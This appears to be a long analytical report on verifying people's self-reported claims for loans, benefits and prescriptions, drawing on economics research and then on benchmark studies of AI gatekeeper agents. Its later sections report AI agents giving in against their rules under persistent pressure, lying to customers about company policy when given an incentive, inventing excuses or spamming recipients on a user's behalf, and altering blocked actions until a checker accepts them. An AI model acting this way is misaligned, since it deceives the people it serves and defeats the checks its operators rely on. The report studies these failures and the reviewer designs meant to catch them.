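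Giving people with weak claims some chance of winning reduces the gain from lying. Suppose that a liar who wins and gets caught still ends up with 30 percent of the prize's value. Honesty is then at least as good as lying if someone with a weak claim is 30 percent as likely to win as someone with a strong claim. However, the prize will sometimes go to a person who needs it less.

### Paying for a check only when it matters

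A lender may not need to know the borrower's takings while she is making her payments. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) sets out the reasoning for cases where one side knows how well a business did and the other can find out only by paying for an audit.

If the lender let the market trader pay less after a bad month without checking, she would report a bad month every month. So her payment has to be the same for every report the lender doesn't check, and can be lower only when the lender checks. The result is an ordinary loan, with a fixed payment and an investigation if she says she can't make it. Townsend used the same argument to explain why insurance policies have deductibles. With a deductible, policyholders don't claim for small losses, so the insurer doesn't have to pay to check them.

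If a check costs $200 and 80 of 1,000 borrowers miss a payment, checking only those 80 costs the lender $16,000 instead of $200,000. Townsend also showed that checking a random share of bad reports can be better than checking all of them, for much the same reason that the agency needs to audit only one claimant in five.

Townsend's two parties know equally little about the future when they sign, and one of them learns the result later. That fits a trader who asks an AI agent to postpone a payment because sales were poor, but not one who claimed double her real income on the application to get a loan she could never afford. A check after her first missed payment would expose the lie, but by then she might have spent the money.

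#### Several applicants for one grant

Checking is also sometimes avoidable when people compete for the same thing. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers a single good that several people want, with no payments allowed. For example, a charity might want to give its one equipment grant to whoever would make the best use of it, on a scale from 0 to 100, but only the applicants know their own numbers. Every number is equally likely, and checking one applicant is as bad for the charity as losing 8 points.

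Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that the best rule names a favoured applicant in advance. With these figures, that applicant gets the grant without a check if nobody else claims more than 40. If somebody does, the charity checks whoever makes the highest claim and gives that person the grant if the claim is true. With two applicants, the charity pays for a check only 60 percent of the time.

Nobody gains by lying under this rule. An ordinary applicant who claims 40 or less gets nothing, and one who claims more can win the grant only by passing a check. The favoured applicant either gets the grant whatever she says or has to pass a check. The cut-off t* is the point at which the charity is indifferent between trusting the favoured applicant and paying to check her. In this example, t*²/200 = c, where c is the cost of checking her, so a cost of 8 gives a cut-off of 40.

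Now suppose she is a cash trader whose claim costs 18 to check, while her rival's still costs 8. The favourite should be the person with the highest t* − c, which is 60 − 18 = 42 for the trader and 40 − 8 = 32 for her rival, so the trader is the favourite. Her rival must claim more than 50 to prompt a check. By contrast, a gatekeeper that insists on documents rejects the people who are most expensive to check.

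Being the favourite may not be worth much. Once a rival's claim passes the cut-off, the charity compares people after subtracting the cost of checking them, which counts against the trader. In one example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, the favourite gets the good only just over 1 percent of the time. A public agency would also struggle to defend naming a favourite, although it could choose one by lot if the applicants looked alike.

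#### Refusing first and checking appeals

Applicants for benefits and loans seldom compete for a single prize. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019), in *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, studied a case closer to an ordinary application, in which a single applicant always wants approval. The gatekeeper already has some evidence about her and can pay to learn the truth. The best rule is to approve her if the evidence is good enough, whatever she says. Otherwise, the gatekeeper refuses unless she appeals, and it checks every appeal.

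For the borrower, the evidence could be her bank deposits. If they are high enough, the lender approves the loan without considering her cash income. Otherwise, she can ask the lender to send someone to look at her stock and watch the stall for a day, but a trader who invented her cash income has no reason to ask for this.

The weak point is that honest people may not appeal either. The health research organisation KFF found that people insured through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, appeal fewer than 1 percent of denied claims. An agent that offers the check in the same conversation as the refusal would probably do better than one that sends a letter about appeal rights, though it would have to pay for more checks.

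### Letting applicants choose

A gatekeeper can also offer terms that honest applicants mind less than dishonest ones do. Economists call this screening. Many US states limit a first opioid prescription for acute pain, often to seven days, and such a short supply can work as a screen.

Suppose a month's pills are worth $300 to someone who wants to sell them, and each visit costs $50 in time and travel. If he gets the whole month's supply in one visit, he makes $250. If the first supply lasts three days, it is worth $30 to him, which doesn't cover the trip. A patient who had surgery yesterday would gladly make the trip for three days of relief and may need no more than that. But a patient who is still in severe pain six weeks after surgery would have to make ten trips a month, at a cost of $500. Limiting supplies to three days therefore works best as a screen soon after an operation, when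 most honest patients need little.

Lenders use small first loans in a similar way. The trader borrows $200, repays it, and can then borrow $400. Someone who never intended to repay gets only $200, and the lender learns from the trader's payments what it could not learn from her statement about her cash. But an honest trader who needs $2,000 of stock before a holiday has to wait for it. A patient cheat could also repay several small loans and then default on a large one.

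The threat of losing future loans also works only if a defaulter can't come back under another name. Giné, Goldberg and Yang (2012), in *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification*, tested this with a lender in rural Malawi, where few people had reliable identity documents. The lender took fingerprints from a randomly chosen group of farmers. Repayment rose substantially among the farmers who had seemed most likely to default, and did not change among the rest. So identity checks can make lying less profitable, even though they can't show whether an applicant is lying about herself.

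Sometimes a gatekeeper can change the product. In 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin replaced it with a version that was harder to misuse but worked the same for patients who took it as prescribed. Misuse of OxyContin fell. But *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) found that heroin deaths then rose faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. The new version worked as a screen, but many of the people it screened out were addicted, and some turned to a more dangerous drug.

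It is hard to think of a choice that honest and dishonest claimants would make differently. Money for food is worth about as much to a woman who secretly lives with her partner as to one who lives alone. Audits suit this case better, because an inspector can find the partner.

### Inconvenience as a filter

Queues and long forms can also screen applicants. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued that such "ordeals" may help a benefit programme even though they waste people's time. If an hour in a queue deters someone with a well-paid job more than someone with no income, the programme saves money that it can spend on people in need.

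This works only if people in need find the ordeal easier to bear than others do, and they often don't. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the closure of US Social Security Administration field offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 percent and stayed lower. Applications fell by only 10 percent, so the people who gave up were more likely than average to have qualified. The effect was especially large for those with little education.

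*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in Indonesia that compared villages where officials enrolled poor families automatically with villages where families had to apply. The families who received money were considerably poorer where they had to apply. The researchers attributed most of this difference to better-off families who didn't apply because they expected to fail the check on their possessions. Making the application more inconvenient did not improve the result further.

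So an application may screen people well when it comes with a check that unqualified people expect to fail. The Indonesian families stayed away mainly because of the check, which supports the case for audits. Closing the American offices, which had made applications easier to complete, drove away many people who would have passed.

AI assistants may further weaken the case for ordeals. A form that takes three hours to fill in is no obstacle to an applicant, honest or not, whose software does it for her. The form would then mainly deter people who don't have such software or don't trust it.

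### When applicants learn the rule

Audits and screens change what applicants do, and so does any published rule for deciding who gets a loan. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game with two moves. The gatekeeper publishes a rule, and each applicant then changes what the gatekeeper will see if approval is worth more than the money and effort the change takes. In the paper's example, a school starts to admit children from homes with many books because it has found that such pupils succeed, and parents fill their attics with books that nobody reads.

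A gatekeeper that expects applicants to pay to raise their scores can set a higher cut-off. Suppose a lender scores borrowers from 0 to 100, and only those who would score 60 or more without paying to raise their score will repay. Each extra point costs a borrower $100, and the loan is worth $1,000 to her, so she will pay for up to 10 points. If the lender announces a cut-off of 60, everyone who starts between 50 and 60 will pay to reach it, and the lender will approve many people who won't repay. If it announces 70 instead, only people who start above 60 will pay to reach it, and the lender will approve only borrowers who will repay.

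Honest borrowers bear the cost. A creditworthy borrower who starts at 62 has to spend $800 to get a loan she already deserved. If the scores of creditworthy borrowers are spread evenly from 60 to 100, a quarter of them have to pay, and they pay $500 on average. The cost also isn't $100 a point for everyone. A borrower with no savings to pay down a debt might have to spend $200 a point, or $1,600 to get from 62 to 70, so she gives up and the lender makes a false denial.

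*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves that this trade-off holds for a broad class of costs. It defines the social burden as the average cost a qualified person would have to incur to get approved. If a lender starts with the rule that would be most accurate if nobody reacted to it, any change that makes the rule more accurate against applicants who do react also increases that burden.

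Milli and colleagues also examined a sample of 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the cut-off to protect against gaming would therefore add more to the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers than on creditworthy white borrowers. The scores are real, but they assumed how hard it is to raise one, so the study is better evidence of which way the gap moves than of how large it is. They suggest that institutions choose a cut-off between the two extremes and accept some gaming.

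Stricter requirements work only for things that are hard to fake. If an applicant can change an answer by typing a different number, she can type whatever number the new rule requires, which is the problem of cheap talk again. A lender's agent should therefore give little weight to what a borrower says about her income in a chat and more to figures that would be hard for her to change.

### Applicants with AI advisers

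Economic models of gaming assume that applicants know the scoring rule and can work out their best response. Few people could do that alone, but they can now ask a language model. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, including loans and public assistance. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), which could not see the scoring rule, advised the applicants where to put their effort. The researchers compared the results with those of an ideal applicant who responded to the rule itself.

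For public assistance, the models' advice raised the average score by 0.18 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the ideal applicant's gain of 0.215. Most of the recommended effort went into lowering income. The simulation treats that as a real change, so we can't tell from it whether people who got this advice would earn less or only report earning less.

The advice hardly worked for loans, raising scores by 0.01 or less, compared with 0.095 for the ideal applicant. The ideal applicant put most of her effort into increasing the number of property loans she held, because the scoring rule happened to reward it. The models largely ignored that number, and no sensible adviser would guess that more property loans make a market trader a better risk. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models do about as well as the theory across most settings, but the loan result suggests that an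 adviser may struggle with a rule it can't work out from common sense. These models are more than a year old, and people can now share refusals and approvals with much stronger ones.

A different concern is that people may be more willing to lie when an assistant files the application for them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who had a machine report for them, about three quarters were honest if they had to write explicit rules for it, about half if they chose example data for it to learn from, and no more than 16 percent if they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

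The vaguer the instruction, the more people cheated, presumably because someone who turns a dial towards profit does not have to lie explicitly. A claimant who asks her assistant to "get me the most you can" is in a similar position. In further experiments, the researchers gave written instructions to language models and human helpers. Both mostly followed honest instructions, but the models were far more likely to follow fully dishonest ones. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task reduced the models' compliance with dishonest instructions but usually did not eliminate it.

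A gatekeeper can respond by asking more specific questions. If the form requires the applicant to confirm in her own words who ate and slept in her home last week, she can't as easily leave the lie to her software. This is only a guess based on the die experiments, which involved small sums and no risk of punishment. The audit formula still holds if an assistant writes the lie, as long as the applicant bears the penalty, and a gatekeeper should make clear to applicants that they will.

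### Secrecy and the right to an explanation

Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping a rule secret is "not a robust solution" to applicants exploiting it, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out by watching who gets approved. In Germany, a campaign collected people's credit reports to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit bureau SCHUFA.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) showed that a secret rule can even make the gatekeeper's own decisions worse. In the earlier example, the lender sets a cut-off of 70, expecting creditworthy borrowers to pay to reach it. Suppose it hides the number and borrowers guess 68. Everyone between 58 and 68 who wants the loan spends enough to reach 68, and the lender turns them all down. It also turns down those who were already at 68 or 69 and thought they were safe, so every creditworthy borrower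 between 60 and 70 loses her loan because the guess was two points too low.

Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in errors the price of opacity. It is not always positive, because a wrong guess can also keep people who don't deserve approval from getting it. But in their experiments with real loan requests, it could be large. Secrecy also did more harm to people with few social connections, who had fewer other borrowers' results to learn from.

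Lenders may still prefer not to tell refused applicants how to succeed next time. In *To Give or Not to Give?*, Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025) model a lender that can advise a refused applicant, for example, to pay off a debt first. Doing so makes her a better borrower, and the lender gains a customer. But if she posts the advice in a forum, others can use it to lie about their own debts. In simulations with three public datasets, as the lender advised more people, a smaller share of refused applicants made real improvements and a larger share lied. A lender that cares only about its own results would often withhold advice, and in the simulations this could harm disadvantaged groups more.

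Chen and colleagues test a subsidy that makes real improvement cheaper, such as free financial training. Lying fell as the subsidy grew and disappeared when improvement cost nothing. Small subsidies sometimes widened the gap between groups, because only people who were already close to qualifying could use them. Unlike audits, subsidies don't require anyone to verify anything, so no honest person gets fined by mistake. But somebody has to pay for them, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether they would be worth the money.

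In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application either to state its specific reasons or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, telling her that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act against many lenders, added that a lender isn't exempt even if its algorithm is too complex to explain. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the Act itself, so only Congress can abolish it.

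The law requires less than full openness. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone. It can name "length of residence" without saying how long would have been enough. That keeps the cut-off secret, but it leaves the borrower guessing, which is the problem Ghalme and colleagues warn about.

The risk of explaining a decision depends on what the explanation reveals. If an agent tells the trader that her stated cash income was too low, and will accept whatever figure she gives next time, she learns which lie to tell. If it tells her that her bank deposits were too low, she can respond by banking more of her takings, which also gives the lender better evidence. She could still inflate the deposits with money borrowed from a relative, but that is harder than typing a new number. The fair way to reduce the risk is to stop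 relying on figures that anyone can change so easily. Hiding the reason instead would also hurt the honest trader who wants to know what went wrong.

Kattwinkel and Knoepfle's result also supports openness about evidence. In their model, the gatekeeper does just as well if the applicant can see what it knows about her, since a liar who sees it still has to pass a check on appeal. They found an exception when the same evidence makes a request both more likely to be genuine and less worth granting. A long history of opioid prescriptions might be an example, because it could mean both that the patient's pain is real and that more pills would be dangerous.

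A claimant must not find out whether she is on this month's audit list until she has answered. The agency can still publish its rules, its penalties and the share of claimants it audits, and the deterrent will be stronger if people know them.

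## Whether an AI agent keeps to its rule under pressure

An agency gains little by publishing its rules and audit rate if a claimant can talk the agent out of applying the rules. All four views of what an agent should do with a self-report assume that it follows its policy. An agent that believes patients about their pain still has a limit on how many pills it may supply. An agent that counts only banked income must keep ignoring the market trader's cash, even after she has explained five times why that is unfair.

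An agent acquiesces when it gives in to a request that its own rules require it to refuse. This differs from being fooled, since a lender's agent that accepts a false income figure may have followed its rule exactly. An agent that acquiesces already has the facts it needs to refuse the loan and approves it anyway.

### Simulated patients who keep asking

The most direct test is *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 19 language models played emergency doctors in 1,425 text consultations. Another model played a patient who wanted something that guidelines advise against: opioids for back pain three days after lifting something, antibiotics for a sinus infection that was probably viral, or a CT scan for an ordinary migraine. Each model playing the doctor received the relevant guideline.

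Over ten exchanges, the patient kept pressing his request, whatever the doctor replied. He used one of five styles of persuasion, such as expressing fear, citing research or challenging the doctor's judgment. Each model went through every combination of request and style five times, for a total of 75 consultations per model. Three other models judged by majority vote whether the doctor had given in. Two physicians independently rated 95 of the conversations and almost always agreed with the panel on that point.

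Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 88 percent of consultations. GPT-5 gave in 17 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never did, although 75 consultations are too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 5 percent. Newer or larger models were not reliably less likely to give in. GPT-5 mini gave in five times as often as the older and smaller GPT-4.1 nano (47 percent versus 9 percent).

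The rate of agreement also varied with the request. Models agreed to opioids in 27.2 percent of consultations, antibiotics in 37.9 percent and CT scans in 44.0 percent. Peng and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to vivid harms such as an overdose than to slow or scattered ones such as radiation exposure, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, lenders have reason to worry, because the harm from an unaffordable loan also develops slowly.

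A model's average can hide a serious weakness on one kind of request. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but ordered the scan in 52 percent of the migraine cases. GPT-5 mini did worst on opioids, agreeing in 56 percent of cases. A clinic considering either model would need to test it on the kinds of request the clinic receives.

The style of persuasion made no significant difference, with rates between 35.1 and 39.3 percent. The study could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more between styles, so smaller differences may exist. Models that gave in to one style tended to give in to the others, which suggests that choosing a model that resists pressure will help more than training a less resistant one to recognise particular tactics.

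These rates may be higher than a real gatekeeper would see. The models' instructions were to "consider" the guidelines and to balance sound advice against the patient's satisfaction, a softer rule than a pharmacy or a lender would write. The models also only had to agree in conversation, not issue a prescription. The models date from October 2025, so all are old by now.

The study also measures yielding to insistence more than belief in false claims. Nobody disputed the patient's symptoms, and the guideline advised against opioids even if everything he said about his back was true. A patient who falsely reports symptoms that would justify the drug doesn't need the agent to break any rule, so a model that never gives in to pressure could still make many false grants.

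### What happens as the conversation goes on

Most models answer correctly at first but change their answer when the user persists. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 scripted conversations in which a patient states an unsafe medical belief and then defends it in four more messages. A reply counted as unsafe agreement if it supported the belief, even with warnings attached. Models agreed 5.9 percent of the time after the first message, so most would have passed a safety test that stopped there. They agreed 58.5 percent of the time after the second message and 75.7 percent after the last.

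GPT-5.4 mini was the firmest model, but it still agreed at least once in half of its conversations. Most of the others can be downloaded by anyone, and many are small, so the average is a poor guide to the best models of 2026. The models were also giving advice, and an agent might be more careful when its reply releases drugs or money.

Instructing models to resist pressure cut unsafe agreement only from 58 percent of replies to 44 percent. Joy and Farhan also had four models reason step by step before answering. Three held out longer, by an average of between a quarter of a message and nearly two messages, and the fourth gave in sooner.

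Applicants used to have to use their own time to press a request, but software can now press it for them. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes six assistants that exchanged messages with simulated recipients to try to recover £350 for a train ticket after the deadline for claims had passed. Grok 4.7 sent 187 emails in 15 simulated days, including 50 to one member of parliament's office. Fable 5.1 falsely blamed a relative's illness for the late claim, and Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the user couldn't complete a bank's identity checks. An applicant's assistant may therefore persist and lie without being asked to.

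Suppose an agent has a 3 percent chance of giving in to each request. If its responses are independent, the chance that it gives in at least once in n requests is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 26 percent for ten requests and 78 percent for 50. Real refusals aren't independent, because some models would refuse however often they were asked. But a gatekeeper that tests its agent with one request per applicant will badly underestimate how often a persistent applicant succeeds.

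### Doctors asked for a drug by name

Human gatekeepers also respond to what people ask for. In the video experiment on sciatica described earlier, doctors were far more likely to prescribe oxycodone when the patient asked for it by name, even though the request also made them more suspicious.

McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Do patient medication requests affect primary care physician prescribing?*, report that the same doctors also saw a patient with arthritis of the knee. When that patient asked for Celebrex, a heavily advertised painkiller that is not an opioid, 53 percent of the doctors would have prescribed it, compared with 24 percent when the patient named no drug. The outcome did not depend on who the patient was, who the doctor was or what kind of practice the doctor worked in, in either case.

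For the patient with sciatica, the request mainly changed which drug the doctors chose. Fischer and colleagues report that 66 percent of the doctors who heard the patient ask for oxycodone would have prescribed some opioid, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 20 percent of doctors who would have prescribed oxycodone on request can't be compared directly with the models' 27 percent for opioids, because the tests differ too much. The doctors watched a five-minute video with a single request, while the models faced ten rounds of argument. Nobody had given the doctors a rule against oxycodone, and sciatica can justify stronger treatment than a strained back. The doctors' result does show that sending a case to a human doesn't remove the applicant's influence over the outcome. A model that refuses 75 times out of 75 may well be harder to persuade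 than many doctors.

### Getting it right four times in a row

An agent that never gives in to pressure could be refusing everyone, so a useful test has to include requests that the agent should grant. Researchers often use tau-bench and its successor, tau²-bench, in which a model plays the customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The agent has a written policy and software tools for looking up and changing records. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks require the agent to refuse and others to make the correct change. The agent passes a task only if the records end up correct and the conversation meets a set of written conditions.

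One measure of reliability is the share of tasks that an agent gets right in each of four separate trials. If the agent has the same chance q of success in every trial, that share is q⁴, so an agent that is right 90 percent of the time gets all four trials right on only 66 percent of tasks. This measure suits a gatekeeper because a refused applicant can start a new conversation. If an agent correctly refuses a liar 95 percent of the time, a liar who tries four times has a 19 percent chance of being let in.

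In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) used this measure on 50 airline tasks, of which 24 required a refusal and 26 a change to a booking. They compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent worked alone. In the second, ordinary software checked the details of each action, such as the booking number and the fare class, before it took effect. In the third, a second instance of the agent's model, with separate instructions, read the whole conversation and the policy before each action, and either allowed the action or told the agent what was missing.

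| Agent | Check on each action | Refused correctly in all four trials (of 24) | Acted correctly in all four trials (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 18 | 5 |
| | Details only | 21 | 5 |
| | Second model | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 |
| | Details only | 24 | 5 |
| | Second model | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 |
| | Details only | 19 | 3 |
| | Second model | 24 | 6 |

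With the second model in place, all three agents refused every rule-breaking request in every trial. The software that saw only the details matched that result for Sonnet 4.6, raising its refusals from 23 to 24, but cut its success on legitimate requests from 50 percent to 19 percent.

The software blocked so many proper actions because it had no access to the conversation. The airline's policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit agreement before cancelling a booking, and the command to cancel looks the same whether or not the customer has agreed. Of the policy's 43 requirements, 29 depended on something in the conversation or on an earlier look-up. The researchers also tested the second model without its checklist and with the conversation hidden, and none of the 104 trials on legitimate requests succeeded.

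Review by a separate model worked better than self-review. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own planned actions against the same policy and checklist, it refused correctly on 20 of the 24 tasks. The separate reviewer did so on all 24, and a smaller, cheaper reviewer did so on 22.

These results cover few tasks, and the second model improved obedience much more than competence. With or without the second model, GPT 5.4 handled only five of the 26 legitimate requests correctly in all four trials. The second model also made almost no difference on phone-company tasks, where the customer has to carry out some of the steps himself. The agent passed 9 of 88 refusal tasks there with the second model and 8 without it.

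The customers in these tests were mostly straightforward, but agents break policy more often when users try to make them. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) found that such users raised the violation rate on airline tasks from 42.5 to 70 percent for GPT-4o, a much older model. Kang and colleagues tried a few false claims of approval or verified identity on GPT 5.4. Correct refusals fell from 24 to between 21 and 23 with the second model, and ranged from 16 to 18 without it. The second model reads the same conversation as the agent, so false claims can mislead both.

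#### The right answer by the wrong route

An agent can also reach the correct result after skipping a required step. A lender's agent might approve the trader's loan without opening her bank records, and she might happen to qualify. A test that measures only the outcome would count this as a success, although the same agent would have approved someone who didn't qualify.

Kang and colleagues measured how often the agent skipped a required look-up before actions that took effect on legitimate requests. Sonnet 4.6 working alone skipped one before 15 percent of these actions, and the second model reduced this to 4 percent. With the software that checked only the details, the share rose to 36 percent, apparently because the agent kept changing the details of a blocked action until the software accepted them.

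*CXBench* (2026) tests whether an agent takes the steps that the rules require as well as whether it completes the request. Its 120 tasks come from regulated services, including banking and government benefits. In the default setting, the agent only prepares a draft. The surrounding software submits it after the customer has confirmed the required fields, so the agent can't skip the confirmation, however the conversation went.

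### Agents that deny people what they are owed

Pressure can also come from the organisation that runs the agent. A lender wants few defaults and an insurer wants to pay few claims, and an agent may serve those aims by telling people who qualify that they don't. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests for this with KnownLieBench, 112 customer-service cases in areas such as refunds, health-insurance claims and debt collection. In 64 of them, a written rule and the customer's record decide the case in her favour, and in the other 48 a denial is correct.

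The researchers first asked each of 18 models, with no customer present, what the customer was entitled to. They scored only the cases that the model answered correctly, so a later false denial could not be due to ignorance. The model then dealt with a simulated customer under private instructions that favoured the outcome the company wanted but did not mention lying.

On average, the models made false claims in about a quarter of the cases where the customer was in the right. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never did, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so once. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 52 to 54 percent of cases, depending on how trusting the customer was at the start. In every area except debt collection, at least 82 percent of the lies involved misstating the company's policy. A claimant would find such a lie hard to recognise because she relies on the agent to tell her the rules.

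When the instructions told the models outright to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation, the average rate of lying rose to about 69 percent. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, rose from under 2 percent to between 36 and 38 percent. GPT-5.5 still never lied. An organisation's instructions can therefore make some, but not all, honest agents lie.

Lies succeeded most often against trusting customers. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18 percent of lies to wary customers succeeded, compared with 58 percent of lies to trusting ones. The customers were simulated and the researchers set their habits, so these results are weak evidence about real people. But few people appeal a refusal, as the health insurance figures showed earlier, and someone who believes a false statement of the rules has no reason to appeal.

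An agent that resists pressure from applicants may still be dishonest with them. Grok-4 gave in to only one of its 75 simulated patients, but a later version, Grok 4.3, made false claims in 22 to 26 percent of KnownLieBench cases. Kimi K2 gave in to six patients, and its successor, K2.5, made false claims in 38 to 40 percent of cases. This evidence is only suggestive because the versions and tasks differ. Still, a lender that chooses the model that refuses most reliably could end up with one that also refuses people who qualify.

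### Who should decide what

No single component handles all of these failures, so a gatekeeper has to divide the decision among several components. A sensible approach is to give each condition to the simplest component that has the information needed to check it.

Fixed code should apply any condition that depends only on records, such as the Utah pilot's drug list or a cap on loans based on banked income. It can also count an applicant's requests across separate conversations and stop an assistant from starting new ones until it succeeds. Code gives the same answer to the fiftieth request as to the first. It does badly when the condition depends on what people said to each other, and a lender that writes such a condition into code will block honest borrowers, as the airline tests showed.

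A second model is suited to checking conditions that depend on what was said in the conversation, such as whether the agent asked a patient on blood thinners about bleeding, or whether a claimant confirmed who ate with her last week. It can establish that the claimant answered, but not that her answer is true. It works best if the applicant can't argue with it directly.

That check has to cover refusals too. The second model in the airline tests reviewed only actions that would change a record, so an agent could have refused a customer who qualified without any review. The model also didn't check promises the agent made in its replies, which can bind an organisation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. Kang and colleagues note that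 operators can review every reply instead, though this takes more calls to the reviewing model.

An operator can also have one model talk to the applicant and another make the judgment. Zuo, Wan and Wang, in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested this with 1,273 medical exam cases and a simulated patient who was convinced of a wrong diagnosis. The patient gave all the facts but stressed those that fitted his view. Six older models were 7 to 39 percentage points less accurate than with a patient who had no such view, and telling them to watch for bias helped little. When a separate reasoning model read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis, accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 points for most of the six.

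Zuo and colleagues gave the final decision to a model designed for careful reasoning, which probably accounts for part of that gain. The airline tests are better evidence that separation itself helps, because the agent and its reviewer were the same model.

The model that talks to applicants can then ask the questions, explain the rules, collect documents and draft a decision, but it should not be able to make exceptions. Its instructions should not mention the lender's target for defaults or the agency's budget, because many models made false claims when they had only an incentive to do so. If a lender wants to take fewer risks, it can lower the cap in the code, where borrowers and regulators can question it.

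A human is still needed mainly when the rules leave room for judgment and no record settles the matter. One such case is the patient who still rates his pain at eight out of ten six weeks after surgery. Code can limit his supply to a few days, and a second model can confirm that the agent asked about fever or numbness, but someone has to examine his back. A person should also hear appeals, including those from people whose circumstances the rule-writers didn't foresee.

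*PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests agents on 132 customer-service cases. In 68 of them, the policy lets the agent offer to pass a refused request to a manager, and in five others the correct action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing. If a gatekeeper refers applicants to a human because they insist, its staff's time will go to the most persistent applicants, who may not be the ones it wrongly refused. It could instead offer a review to everyone it refuses, and also have staff check a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested.

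The law may limit that choice. From January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers who are stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A fast handover helps honest applicants whom the agent has misunderstood, but it also lets liars try again with a person.

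Peng and colleagues warn that human oversight can fail because clinicians tend to accept a computer's recommendation, and because the pressure that works on models can also work on clinicians. A doctor who takes over the request should therefore check the patient's prescription history and form a view of what the rules allow before reading the agent's draft or the patient's ten messages.

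## What each kind of mistake costs

Even a doctor who reads the records first may find that the rules allow either answer. She then has to decide without knowing whether the patient is lying. Her best choice depends on how much harm she would do by refusing him if he is honest, and how much by granting his request if he isn't.

### Granting, refusing or checking

Let q be the chance that an applicant is lying, given everything the gatekeeper knows. Let B be the harm from refusing an honest applicant and H the harm from granting a liar's request. Granting does harm only if the applicant is lying, so its expected harm is qH. Refusing does harm only if the applicant is honest, so its expected harm is (1 − q)B. Granting is better when qH is less than (1 − q)B, or equivalently when q is below B / (B + H).

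Suppose q is 5 percent, B is 10 and H is 40, with B and H in the same unit. The threshold is 10/50, or 20 percent. Because q is below it, the gatekeeper should grant the request rather than refuse it. The average loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2 from granting and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from refusing. If the loss from a reliable check is only 1, checking is better still, because it prevents both kinds of mistake.

The answer is different for a request to renew a blood-pressure drug. Few people want these pills without needing them, and those who get them anyway usually come to little harm, so we can set H to 2 and keep the other numbers the same. The expected loss from granting is now 0.1, compared with 1 for a check. The gatekeeper should grant the request without checking unless the chance of a lie exceeds 50 percent.

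| Harm from a false grant | Cost of granting | Cost of refusing | Cost of checking | Best choice | Best choice if no check exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (blood-pressure refill) | 0.1 | 9.5 | 1 | Grant | Grant |
| 40 | 2 | 9.5 | 1 | Check | Grant |
| 400 | 20 | 9.5 | 1 | Check | Refuse |

The last column is the one that applies to the patient's pain, which nobody can check.

A check that costs c is the best choice when q is between c/H and 1 − c/B, which is 2.5 to 90 percent in the first example. Doctors have long reasoned this way about diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, showed that a doctor should withhold treatment when disease is unlikely enough, treat when it is likely enough, and order a test in between.

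Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose that requiring documents catches nine in ten liars, but 20 percent of honest applicants can't produce them. The check costs 1 to run, and its mistakes add 0.2 for the liars it misses and 1.9 for the honest applicants it turns away. The total is 3.1, which is more than the cost of granting every request unchecked. If only 2 percent of honest applicants fail, the total falls to about 1.4 and the check is worth having.

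People who would believe applicants and people who would insist on records may therefore disagree partly about numbers, and each group could be right about a different drug. A test for lying changes q for one applicant, while audits and penalties lower it for all applicants.

### What patients lose when doctors cut their opioids

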